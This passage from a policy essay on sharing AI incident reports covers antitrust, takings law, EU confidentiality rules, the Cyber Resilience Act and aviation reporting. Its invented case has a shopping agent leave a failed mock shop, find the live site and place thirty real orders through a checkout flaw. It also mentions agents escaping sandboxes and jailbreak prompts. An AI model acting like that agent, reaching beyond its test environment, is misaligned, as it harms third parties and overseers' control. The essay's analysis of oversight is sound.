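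SAFE would not have bound OpenAI anyway. Tech.eu reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members of the alliance. They are four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, and models from two of them caused the incidents that prompted the proposal. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. The software company GitLab announced in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it joined on 19 October. More members like GitLab would help SAFE learn how agents fail in ordinary businesses, but would teach it much less about unreleased frontier models.

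Joining the alliance also doesn't commit a company to SAFE's rules, which are still a draft. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* listed SAFE as a current request for comments. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as a scheme for learning rather than for blame or enforcement, so a member that missed a deadline would probably risk its reputation and perhaps its membership.

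The draft has no safe harbour either. A member would have to write down what went wrong within four business days, probably before it understood the event, and a plaintiff might later obtain that account. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback", which is encouraging, but the companies with the most to report are largely outside the alliance.

OpenAI says it would support reporting rules set by legislation or regulation, though it has not committed to a deadline. A company may sincerely prefer a statute to a scheme like SAFE because a statute also binds its competitors and can protect those who report, but supporting a law that doesn't exist yet also requires little of the company.

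### Why companies that pool data worry about antitrust law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses. Competitors may exchange information, but courts look at what they exchange and how it affects competition. A log of thirty stray orders is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but a report that reveals the launch date or planned price of Larch's next agent might.

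Companies can also use a pool to agree not to compete on safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875m for colluding with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. The three carmakers had used technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust to agree not to compete on cleaning it more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers could similarly move from comparing safeguards to agreeing not to build stronger ones.

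Because reciprocal access keeps non-contributors out of the pool, an excluded developer could also accuse the members of a boycott if the warnings become important enough for running a competitive business. Clear membership rules that any developer can meet would make this claim harder to win.

Companies can manage these risks, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement shows. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. But in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance. If a federal statute requires a company to hand over data, the company has a much simpler defense to an antitrust claim, since it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals.

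Representative Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed two exemptions for voluntary cooperation. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, in good faith and only to deal with those risks. The second would let them coordinate to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. They would have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing beforehand, and specify the risk and the restriction.

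The second exemption would change more than the first. Companies can probably already exchange incident reports lawfully if they are careful, but an agreement between rivals to hold back their products is the kind of conduct antitrust law is meant to stop. Under the exemption, if Larch and two competitors discovered that their agents could all escape from the same kind of sandbox, they could agree to delay release until they had fixed the problem.

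Both exemptions have limits:

- A company would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and exclusively for the permitted purpose. "Exclusively" allows no more than an insubstantial use for anything else.
- A company that received information would need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it.
- The Attorney General or the Commission could ask a court to stop the cooperation. The exemption would not protect companies that either of them determined were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.
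- The information exemption would not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of "price or cost information".

The last limit could make data compensation awkward, because the three companies would have to discuss what Larch's test set cost in order to split the $6m. Congress presumably means the cost of commercial products, but the amendment makes no exception for the cost of a safety test. A neutral administrator could collect the figures and send each company only its own bill.

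The amendment also covers only listed risks, such as help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of control over a model and theft of model weights. Larch could argue that an agent that leaves its mock website has the potential to escape its developer's control. It would have more difficulty fitting an agent that gave dangerous medical advice under one of the listed risks. Companies could still exchange reports about such an agent, but they would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

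In July, members of both houses introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, whose stated purpose is to establish how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier-model risks. The American Institute of Physics' record of the legislation, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists nine co-sponsors for the House bill, five Republicans and four Democrats, and one Republican for the Senate version. Both bills face the same deadline in Congress as the AI reporting bills.

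An antitrust exemption makes it safer to share but doesn't oblige anyone to do so. It may be enough for a developer that stays out of a pool because it fears antitrust law, but a developer with nothing to gain from reporting will still stay out.

### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

A statute that compels companies to share data has a different legal weakness. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, so a company can argue that the government must pay for data it orders the company to give away.

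The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6m on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the EPA to register its pesticides. Amendments to FIFRA in 1978 let the agency disclose safety data to the public and use one company's data to assess a competitor's product, sometimes with compensation. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

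The Court agreed that data could be property if state law protected them as trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it, so the owner loses that value when the government discloses the data or lets a competitor use them. But the Court then asked whether Monsanto had reasonably expected the agency to keep the data confidential when it submitted them. The answer depended on the date:

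| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise of confidentiality | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency could not disclose trade secrets or use them for a competitor without permission | A taking, if Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The agency could use and disclose the data under the new rules | No taking |

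For the last period, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to submit its data in exchange for the right to sell a pesticide. The conditions were also rationally related to a legitimate public aim. The Court didn't block the law even for the middle period. Monsanto had to go through the statute's arbitration process first and could then sue the government for anything it was still owed.

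According to a footnote in the judgment, a company loses a trade secret only if disclosure takes away an advantage over its competitors. If customers stop buying a product because disclosure reveals that it is harmful, those lost sales don't count. Larch therefore couldn't demand compensation merely because its test results were embarrassing.

### Tobacco recipes and raisins

Two later cases make it harder to rely on *Monsanto*. In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand by weight, and the state could publish the lists if it found that doing so could reduce health risks. The companies had kept this information secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down the requirement as a taking without compensation.

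In the lead opinion, Judge Torruella didn't consider it enough that Massachusetts had given the companies plenty of notice and that they could have stopped selling tobacco there. The companies would lose valuable secrets, and in return the state offered only permission to go on selling a lawful product. If notice alone were enough, a state could take any trade secret by announcing its plan in advance. Massachusetts also had little evidence that publishing full recipes would improve anyone's health.

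In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the raisins it took from growers, just as it would for land. To support prices, a federal programme required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year and 30% in the next, and sometimes paid them nothing for it. The Horne family refused, and the government ordered them to pay about $680,000.

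The government had relied on *Monsanto*, arguing that the growers accepted the condition by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling produce is not a special government benefit that officials can withhold until the seller gives up a constitutional right. It distinguished *Monsanto* because the data in that case concerned the dangers of pesticides.

*Horne* involved physical goods, which the growers no longer had once the government took them. Larch still has its test results after sharing a copy, so a court would probably use *Monsanto*'s more flexible approach. In 2023 another appeals court applied *Horne* to a rule that made publishers give the government free copies of their books, but those were physical copies.

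### Applying the cases to test results

A hypothetical federal law takes effect on 1 January 2028 and requires developers to give a shared body the results and methods of their tests for dangerous capabilities. The body may pass them on to other developers, and Larch receives no payment.

The clearest problem would arise if the new law gave competitors data that Larch had already submitted to an agency under a promise of confidentiality. That would resemble the middle period in *Monsanto*. The exact terms of the promise matter. Californian officials may forward incident reports to other parts of government, so a developer there can't reasonably expect that only one office will see its report, though it has a better reason to expect that competitors won't. If Larch had submitted the data without any promise, its claim would be much weaker, as Monsanto's was for data submitted before 1972.

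A 2028 law might order Larch to hand over old, private studies, which the 1978 law didn't require of Monsanto. Larch would have paid for tests in 2027 without knowing that its competitors would get them, and it would receive nothing in exchange. This is closer to the tobacco recipes than to pesticide registration, so a cautious legislature would exclude old tests or pay for them.

Larch can't claim to be surprised by a duty to share tests it runs after the law takes effect. But *Reilly* and *Horne* suggest that notice may not be enough without a real benefit in return. Pesticide companies got that benefit in the form of a registration, which frontier developers mostly don't need. The government would argue that a model capable of helping with a cyberattack is more like a pesticide than like the raisins in *Horne*. Larch would answer that its shopping agent is an ordinary commercial product.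 The government's argument seems stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities than for tests of how well an agent shops, but courts don't have to accept it in either case.

If Larch won, a duty to share data for free could become expensive for taxpayers. Compensation normally depends on what the owner lost, often the market value. If Larch could have charged two competitors $2m each for its test set, the government might owe it about $4m, and the public would pay instead of the competitors.

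To reduce the risk, the law could require results but not reusable tests, apply only to future data, and connect each required item to a specific danger. It could also offer something in return, such as a safe harbour or access to everyone else's data. Finally, it could let competitors use Larch's data only to fix safety problems, so that Larch would lose less of its advantage.

Incident logs carry much less risk than test sets. They are valuable to competitors mostly as warnings, which Larch doesn't sell. Some facts in them, such as the orders that the supplier received, aren't secret. But a log can still contain valuable details about how an agent works.

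Companies may also object on free speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring large social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A report of what an agent did is more factual and less controversial, so it should be easier to defend. The objection still matters because a successful speech claim can stop a law, whereas a successful takings claim against the federal government usually leads only to payment.

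### Property and business freedom in the EU

In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights limits what a sharing law can require. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. Under Article 17, the EU may deprive owners of their property only in the public interest, under conditions set by law and with fair compensation. It may also regulate how owners use their property as far as the general interest requires, without automatically owing them compensation.

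Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, leave their essence intact, and be proportionate. To judge proportionality, courts ask whether the measure can achieve a genuine public aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work equally well, and whether the burden on the company is excessive compared with the benefit.

*Sky Österreich* (2013) is a close match for unpaid sharing. Sky had bought exclusive rights to broadcast Europa League football in Austria, and an EU directive required it to let other broadcasters use short extracts in their news programmes. Those broadcasters had to pay only Sky's extra cost of giving them access, which in this case was nothing. Sky wanted them to contribute to what it had paid for the rights.

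The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule. Sky had bought its rights after the directive came into force, so it couldn't claim an established property right to charge what it liked. The rule restricted Sky's business, but the extracts could last no more than 90 seconds, could appear only in general news programmes and had to identify their source. The Court considered this a fair balance between Sky's freedom and the public's access to information. It also accepted that a higher price might prevent some broadcasters from using the extracts.

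As in *Monsanto*, timing mattered. An EU duty to share new incident logs would probably pass the same test if it limited how the logs were used and capped payment at the cost of handing them over. A duty to give away complete test sets would be harder to defend. Larch could say that sharing only the results would protect the public nearly as well, and that competitors could afford to pay for the rest. It could also argue that handing over a secret test set destroys most of its value, which is much closer to taking property than showing 90 seconds of football is.

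### Requiring companies to join

A statute can also require companies to join a membership body. In the United States, most stockbrokers that deal with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation whose rules a federal agency must approve. An AI law could require frontier developers to join an approved exchange and let the exchange decide what a report must contain. The exchange could update its forms when agents start failing in new ways, without waiting for legislators.

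Compulsory membership would reach the developers that have stayed out of SAFE, and government supervision would reduce the antitrust risk. But the property objections would apply again, because companies would no longer join by choice. American courts have also begun to question how much power private regulators may have. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the supervising agency had reviewed the decision. An AI exchange would need the same kind of review before expelling a developer.

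Until there is a statute, government agencies that buy AI services could require their suppliers to report incidents to SAFE or a similar exchange. Suppliers would get a contract in return, the kind of bargain the Court accepted in *Monsanto*. The requirement would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wherever they want government business. To cover escapes like Larch's, it would have to apply to suppliers' internal tests as well as the products the agencies buy.

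## Writing the exceptions

If Larch had to send its whole log to every other developer, it would expose the supplier's staff and its own methods. It might also expose a security flaw. Suppose Larch's investigation shows how the agent got through the supplier's checkout, which accepts orders from unverified accounts. The supplier hasn't fixed this flaw yet, so anyone who read about it could place false orders.

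A hand-over duty therefore needs exceptions, but a broad enough exception lets a company report nothing at all.

### Seven exceptions, worded narrowly and broadly

The wordings below are invented.

| Exception | Harm it prevents | Narrow wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Competitors copy a method that the developer paid for | The developer may remove a passage that reveals a trade secret if it describes the passage and gives its reason | The developer need not share confidential business information |
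| Personal data | People in the logs lose their privacy | The developer must remove names and other identifying details | The developer need not share records that contain personal data |
| Privilege and self-incrimination | Clients stop being frank with lawyers, or people have to give evidence against themselves | The developer may keep legal advice but must report the facts | The developer need not share anything that lawyers requested or that could create liability |
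| Unrepaired vulnerabilities | Attackers use a flaw before anyone fixes it | The shared body may hold back technical details until a fix is available, for up to 30 days | The developer need not report a flaw until someone has repaired it |
| Details that help attackers | Readers repeat the attack | The shared body may remove the steps that would let a reader repeat the attack | The developer need not share information that could assist misuse |
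| National security | Hostile states learn about secret defences or sources | A named authority may restrict a specific item and must review the restriction every six months | The developer need not share information that it considers sensitive for national security |
| Small companies | Paperwork overwhelms a small firm | A small developer gets ten more days and a shorter form | The duty does not apply to small developers |

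Larch's instructions to its agent might qualify as a trade secret if Larch takes reasonable steps to protect them. "Confidential business information" is much wider and could cover anything Larch hasn't made public. Under that wording, a company that hadn't disclosed an incident could argue that the incident itself was confidential. The narrower trade-secret wording requires Larch to justify each redaction, as California does for published risk summaries.

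The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, treats any information about an identifiable person as personal data. Larch's log contains the name of a sales clerk who emailed the agent about an order, and most logs of agents that deal with people will contain something similar. The broad wording would therefore exempt most logs, even though other developers can learn from the event without knowing the clerk's name.

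American law protects what a client tells a lawyer in order to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this privilege doesn't extend to the underlying facts. Larch can keep its lawyer's opinion on whether it owes the supplier money, but it can't make thirty orders secret by describing them to the lawyer. Under the broad wording, Larch could come close to doing that by having its lawyers request the whole investigation.

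Corporations have no right against self-incrimination under the US Constitution, though their employees do. EU law gives companies a limited one. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission could demand facts and documents from a company but could not force it to admit breaking the law. A reporting form can comply with both rules if it covers what the agent did, not whether Larch broke the law, and doesn't require a personal statement from any engineer. Exempting anything that could create liability would go much too far, because the worst incidents usually create the most liability.

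An exception for unrepaired vulnerabilities needs an end date. Developers can make an agent less likely to leave a mock website, but they may never be certain that it won't. If Larch could wait for a complete repair before reporting, it might never have to report.

Some details of a failure remain dangerous after the developer has fixed it. A prompt that bypasses one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's model, so the industry-wide body may have to withhold the exact prompt from most readers indefinitely. But an exception for anything that "could assist misuse" would cover almost any honest account of a failure, because such an account shows attackers where to look. A narrower exception would cover only the steps someone would need to repeat the attack.

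A national-security exception could protect, for instance, how an intelligence agency learned of a plan to steal model weights. But if the developer decides what is sensitive, it can withhold nearly any report about a powerful model, particularly if it sells to the armed forces.

Small companies have the best claim to lighter paperwork, but their claim to a full exemption is weak because a small developer can release a very capable model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for hardware and software, still requires small manufacturers to report, but exempts them from fines if they miss the first 24-hour deadline. It also requires national authorities to run a helpdesk for them. This is more useful than the Data Act's full exemption for small firms from non-emergency requests, at least if the aim is to learn from every serious incident.

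### Sharing part of a report

When an exception applies, the company or the shared body can usually still share something. It has five main options.

**Redaction** removes the dangerous or private parts of a report and keeps the rest. Larch could black out the clerk's name and most of its agent's instructions. A redacted report should mark each cut and give the reason for it, because otherwise readers may assume the report is complete.

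**Delay** suits information that will become safe to share, such as the flaw in the supplier's checkout. For companies still dealing with an incident, Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the incident is over. A delay should come with an order to preserve evidence. EU law requires companies to keep the logs of some AI systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that builds gradually.

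**Restricted recipients** can receive details that would be dangerous to publish. Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels limit how far recipients may share information. One label restricts the information to the recipient's own organisation. The related Permissible Actions Protocol covers what recipients may do with the information. Larch's shared body could send details of the checkout flaw only to the supplier and the company that built its website.

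**Aggregation** combines many reports into a total or a trend. An industry body could report in a bulletin that six of ten developers had seen agents leave a mock website, which would give the other four a reason to check their logs. Aggregation protects companies less well in a small industry. If only one developer makes shopping agents, a bulletin about "one shopping agent" identifies that developer.

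Under **full disclosure to one trusted body**, Larch gives the body nearly everything, and the exceptions limit what the body sends to others. The body can check that a supposed trade secret really is one and find patterns that Larch couldn't have known about. It also becomes an attractive target for hackers. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted raised the risks of both leaks and attacks on the reporting system. The body should therefore not collect passwords, model weights or anything else that it doesn't need for learning.

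### How the Cyber Resilience Act handles exceptions

The Cyber Resilience Act combines delayed sharing with limits on who receives the information. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. The other is a severe incident that affects a product's security. An incident that did no damage still counts as severe if it could have weakened the product's protection of important data or functions.

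The act applies to products on the EU market, so it wouldn't cover a test of Larch's unreleased agent. If Larch later sold the agent as downloadable software and criminals exploited a flaw in it, Larch would have to report under Article 14. The text of the act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these stages:

| Deadline | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Early warning, with the countries where the product is available, if known | The same, and whether the manufacturer suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
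| 72 hours after it becomes aware | General nature of the flaw and the exploit, steps taken, steps users can take, and how sensitive the information is | Nature of the incident, first assessment, steps taken, steps users can take, and how sensitive the information is |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available: severity, impact, any known attacker, and details of the fix | One month after the 72-hour notification: detailed description, likely cause and protective measures |

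The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes at the same time to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally the one in the country where the manufacturer makes its main cybersecurity decisions. That CSIRT must forward it without delay to the CSIRTs of the other countries where the product is available. The CSIRT also gives its national market regulator the information needed to enforce the act.

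Under the act, the report doesn't go to competitors, but they may eventually learn about the flaw in other ways. The manufacturer must tell affected users, and the CSIRT can tell the public if necessary. Once a fix is available, ENISA adds the publicly known vulnerability to a European database if the manufacturer agrees.

Article 15 lets anyone report other vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses voluntarily. But in October 2026 the platform still accepted only compulsory reports, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

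### When a CSIRT may delay a report

Article 16 allows two levels of restriction. At the first, the CSIRT that receives a report may delay sending it to the other CSIRTs, while ENISA keeps full access. The manufacturer can ask for a delay, but the CSIRT decides.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the test. The security risks of forwarding the report must outweigh the benefits, and handling restrictions such as the Traffic Light Protocol must be insufficient to control those risks. At least one of four conditions must also hold:

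1. The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours. If it doesn't, the CSIRT must forward the report.
2. The report contains enough information to create an attack. The CSIRT must forward it once effective protection is available.
3. The CSIRT can give the others enough information to protect their countries without the full report. It must send the rest once effective protection is available.
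4. The CSIRT learned of the flaw while acting as an intermediary between the people who found it and the manufacturer. It can wait until the delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties consent.

A CSIRT may also withhold a report from another CSIRT that can't keep it confidential, or from the platform if hackers have compromised it.

Suppose Larch has its European headquarters in Vienna and sells its agent in Austria, Germany and France. It learns at 9 am on Monday that criminals are exploiting a flaw. It must send an early warning by 9 am on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 am on Thursday. If Larch announces at 9 am on Thursday that it expects a fix within 72 hours, the Austrian CSIRT may keep the notification from its German and French counterparts until 9 am on Sunday. If there is no effective protection by then, the Austrian CSIRT can't extend the delay on that ground.

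The second level also restricts ENISA's access, but only for the 72-hour notification of a vulnerability. For this restriction to apply, the manufacturer must indicate that attackers have exploited the flaw only in the receiving CSIRT's country, that forwarding the notification would probably reveal information contrary to that country's essential interests, or that forwarding it would create an imminent high security risk. ENISA then learns only that a notification exists, what kind of product and exploit it concerns, and that the manufacturer raised security grounds. If ENISA sees a systemic risk to the EU market, it must recommend that the CSIRT release the full notification, but it can't order the release.

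This arrangement gives manufacturers considerable influence. Larch could restrict ENISA's access at first just by ticking a box, and a company is poorly placed to interpret "essential interests". The first level is a better model for an AI law because each ground is specific and most have a clear end point.

### Should governments receive unrepaired flaws?

Many security researchers thought manufacturers should not have to tell governments about unrepaired flaws at all. They wrote to EU policymakers while the act was still a draft, and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) sets out their argument. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that joined the letter, the signatories were 56 experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab.

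They argued that dozens of agencies would have a live database of unfixed flaws, which would attract hackers. Leaving out the technical details might not help, because a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw after learning that it exists. Governments might also use the flaws for spying. Researchers might stop telling manufacturers about flaws if each message could trigger many government notifications.

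The signatories wanted manufacturers to report vulnerabilities only after a fix was public, and within 72 hours of its release. They also asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks. The final law still requires reports before a fix exists, and Articles 14 to 17 contain no such ban. It does limit the duty to report vulnerabilities to those that a malicious actor has exploited, which excludes those that only good-faith researchers have used.

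That limit is part of the reply, because at least one attacker already knows about any flaw that a manufacturer must report. Keeping defenders uninformed therefore protects users only from the other attackers. Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's national CSIRT, adds in *CRA Vulnerability Reports* (2025) that his colleagues regularly share sensitive information safely. They can leave out the code that exploits a flaw, or restrict who sees a script that finds vulnerable systems. He concludes that "this information is too sensitive" should not be an excuse for withholding a report from other CSIRTs.

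Lendl also rejects waiting for a promised fix, because manufacturers have broken such promises too often. The Commission adopted his test about handling restrictions almost unchanged but allowed the 72-hour wait. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, two groups that represent companies and security researchers wanted more flexibility because manufacturers often need longer to develop and test a fix. The 72-hour limit seems a reasonable compromise, since the CSIRT can still use another ground for waiting if the report would give readers enough detail to carry out an attack.

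Handling labels are much weaker protection against governments. The two groups point out that most EU countries have no laws or formal policies on how governments may use, keep or handle vulnerability information. Lendl's argument depends on recipients following the labels, and an intelligence service with access to the reports may have reasons not to. The law establishing an AI scheme should ban offensive use and let the shared body refuse to send exploit details to any agency that won't accept the ban.

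The objection applies to only part of most AI incident reports. Attackers gain a great deal from learning about the checkout flaw, but little from a warning that agents look for live websites when a mock one fails.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act sets confidentiality rules for the Commission, national regulators and everyone else involved in applying the act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, public and national security, investigations, legal proceedings and classified information. Article 55 applies the same rules to information from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including their reports of serious incidents.

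The article also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and exercise their powers, to secure that data, and to delete it when they no longer need it. A body that compares incidents over many years would therefore need to decide early which lessons it can keep without the original files.

Article 78's confidentiality rules don't affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. So the Commission's AI Office could probably tell every developer that an agent had left a mock website, without naming Larch or revealing its instructions. But the article doesn't require the Office to do so.

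The fifth paragraph sets the conditions for sharing confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary, comply with any relevant international and trade agreements, and be covered by a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision because the AI Office may receive reports that would help protect Americans. Only regulatory authorities can receive the information, so an industry association or a non-profit database wouldn't qualify.

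### Who judges an exception

A company usually knows best which details would reveal its methods or help an attacker. It also has the strongest reason to exaggerate those risks. Larch might sincerely believe that its agent's instructions are a trade secret, but it might also prefer that nobody read them because they are carelessly written.

The shared body has less reason to hide Larch's mistakes, and it knows what other developers have already reported. But it may misjudge how valuable a secret is, and it doesn't bear the loss if competitors copy the secret.

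*Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina's response in CircleID to the draft Shared AI Findings Exchange, proposes that individual reports stay confidential and their lessons be made public, with exceptions that are "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". The company could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but it would not be the sole judge of whether publication was safe. Accascina, a pilot and former official at the United Nations Development Programme, worries that companies will otherwise treat embarrassment and commercial inconvenience as safety risks.

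The Cyber Resilience Act's first level of delay meets most of these conditions. The grounds for delay are fairly narrow and most of them expire, and the CSIRT must immediately give ENISA its reasons and a date for sending the report. The Act is weakest on review. The Cybersecurity Coalition, one of the two groups that commented on the draft rules, asked for a clear process for settling disputes over delays, but the final regulation doesn't contain one.

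Accascina doesn't specify who should have the last word. In one workable procedure, Larch would mark the passages it wants to protect and give a reason for each. The shared body would decide within five working days, and Larch could appeal to an independent reviewer, who would have ten more. Everyone else would receive the undisputed parts in the meantime. The disputed passages should stay confidential during the appeal, because Larch can't take back a secret once competitors have read it. A short deadline matters because other developers' agents keep running while the parties argue, which is also why companies might want a long one.

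An independent reviewer can't help if Larch never reports the incident. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake even if the pilot doesn't report it, whereas an AI oversight body depends on what companies volunteer. A company should therefore have to tell the shared body that an incident occurred, even when it claims an exception for most of the details.

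### Larch's incident record

The invented record below shows what other developers would receive under the narrow wordings. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a report about a compromised agent should contain. The record's entries for the agent's memory, tools and permissions come from that list. The researchers focused on attacks against agents but think their description of the agent could also suit incidents that an agent causes.

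Larch gives the shared body everything except the password and the lawyer's opinion.

| Field | Larch's entry | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The mock shop failed to load, so the agent found the live site and placed thirty orders | Shared | Other developers can search their logs for the same behaviour |
| Agent and version | Name and number of an unreleased model | Redacted to "unreleased shopping agent" | The name identifies Larch and reveals its plans |
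| Tools and permissions | Browser, email and unrestricted internet access | Shared | Developers need to know whether their own tests have the same weakness |
| Instructions to the agent | Three pages | Redacted to the two sentences about completing orders | The rest reveals Larch's methods and had no part in the incident |
| Agent's memory | The live site's address and an account password | Redacted to "the agent saved the live site's address" | The saved address could send it back there, but the password could help an intruder |
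| Action log | 412 steps, with emails from the sales clerk | Redacted to the steps between the failed page and the first order, without names | The remaining steps add little, and the clerk has a right to privacy |
| Flaw in the checkout | How the site accepts orders from unverified accounts | Delayed until the supplier fixes it, for up to 30 days | Anyone who read it now could place false orders |
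| Cause and repair | The network filter was off; Larch now allows only approved addresses | Shared | It gives other developers a safeguard to check |
| Supplier's identity | Company name and contact details | Withheld | It exposes the supplier and teaches developers nothing |
| Lawyer's opinion | Whether Larch owes the supplier compensation | Withheld | It is privileged, and the facts appear in other fields |

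Larch should tell the supplier about the checkout flaw at once, because only the supplier can repair it. If the supplier hasn't repaired it after 30 days, the shared body would still have to be careful about how much technical detail it shares. It could tell other developers that the agent had exploited weak account checks but leave out the steps that would let a reader do the same.

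## Passing reports on while protecting those who report

Even after a scheme has removed trade secrets and dangerous details, a report can hurt the person who wrote it. Suppose the network filter was off during Larch's test because an engineer had disabled it to fix a fault and forgotten to turn it back on. She may be the only person who knows this. If she writes it down, Larch could dismiss her, a regulator could fine Larch, and the supplier's lawyers could quote her in court. But her explanation is the part of the record that would help other developers most, because they would know what to check.

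### From the engineer to other developers

The receiving body logs when her report arrived, confirms receipt and picks out anything urgent. A leak would do the most damage at this stage because the report still contains every name. The report could also sit unread while other developers run agents with the same weakness.

An analyst then checks the account, ideally by calling the engineer. Checking can be difficult when an incident involves agents. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent may run on several computers whose clocks disagree, and that the people involved may give different versions of what happened. An analyst who can't ask questions may pass on the wrong explanation, so confidential reporting, in which the body knows the reporter's name but keeps it secret, usually produces better evidence than anonymous reporting.

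Next, the analyst removes details that identify people. If the report still mentions "the engineer on duty on the night of 14 March", her colleagues will know who she is. But if the analyst also removes the fact that somebody had disabled the filter, other developers won't learn what went wrong.

Someone must then decide whether to forward the report. A cautious official may hold back a report that embarrasses a large developer, and a careless one may send it to people who have no use for it. A rule requiring officials to forward certain reports within a fixed time prevents the delay, but officials could still send those reports to the wrong people.

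When a report is passed on, the new recipient may have powers that the first one lacked. If the industry-wide body promised not to punish an engineer who reported a problem, that promise doesn't bind a regulator that later receives her report, unless a law or contract extends the promise. Limits on how a report can be used therefore have to apply to every later recipient.

Finally, the engineer should hear what came of her report. If she hears nothing, she may not bother to report next time, and the body won't find out whether the repair worked.

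### A voluntary report in EU aviation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers nearly all of these stages for civil aviation. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and certain other staff must report within 72 hours any listed kind of event that may pose a significant risk. Their employer then has another 72 hours to notify the authority. Employers must also run a voluntary reporting system for everything else.

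Under Article 5, a company must send its authority the details of any voluntary report that "may involve an actual or potential aviation safety risk". The company makes the first judgement about risk, but the words "may" and "potential" leave it little room to keep a serious report to itself. The authority is usually a national one, but companies certified by the EU's aviation safety agency report to that agency. A member state can also require companies to send in every voluntary report.

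Suppose a pilot tells her airline on 1 March that two taxiways at an airport have confusingly similar signs. Nobody has taken a wrong turn yet. If the airline finds a potential risk, the report might travel like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The pilot reports the signs to her airline |
| Early March | The airline forwards the report "in a timely manner", with no fixed number of days |
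| 10 March | The national authority enters it in its database |
| By 31 March | The airline sends the authority any preliminary analysis and planned action |
| By 9 April | The authority transfers the report to the European Central Repository |
| By 1 June | The airline sends its final analysis, where required |

The European Central Repository, which the European Commission manages, holds occurrence reports from the whole EU. Each national authority must transfer all the safety information in its database to the repository, so it can't withhold an embarrassing report.

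The authority may never record personal details, such as the pilot's name or address, in its database. But the mandatory fields include the operator, the aircraft's registration and the call sign. Anyone with the airline's staff roster could use these to work out who was flying. Under the regulation, a report without personal details is "disidentified". An "anonymised" report must also leave out the company's name and anything else that could reveal who reported. An AI law that borrowed these terms would need to choose carefully between them, because a disidentified version of the engineer's report would still name Larch.

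Aviation regulators and accident investigators in the EU can search the repository online. Airlines, manufacturers, airports, researchers and foreign authorities have to ask a contact point, which decides case by case and supplies only what the applicant's purpose strictly requires. Information unrelated to the applicant's equipment, operations or field normally comes in aggregated or anonymised form. Individual pilots and controllers can ask only about their own work. Journalists can't apply, though each country must publish a safety review at least once a year.

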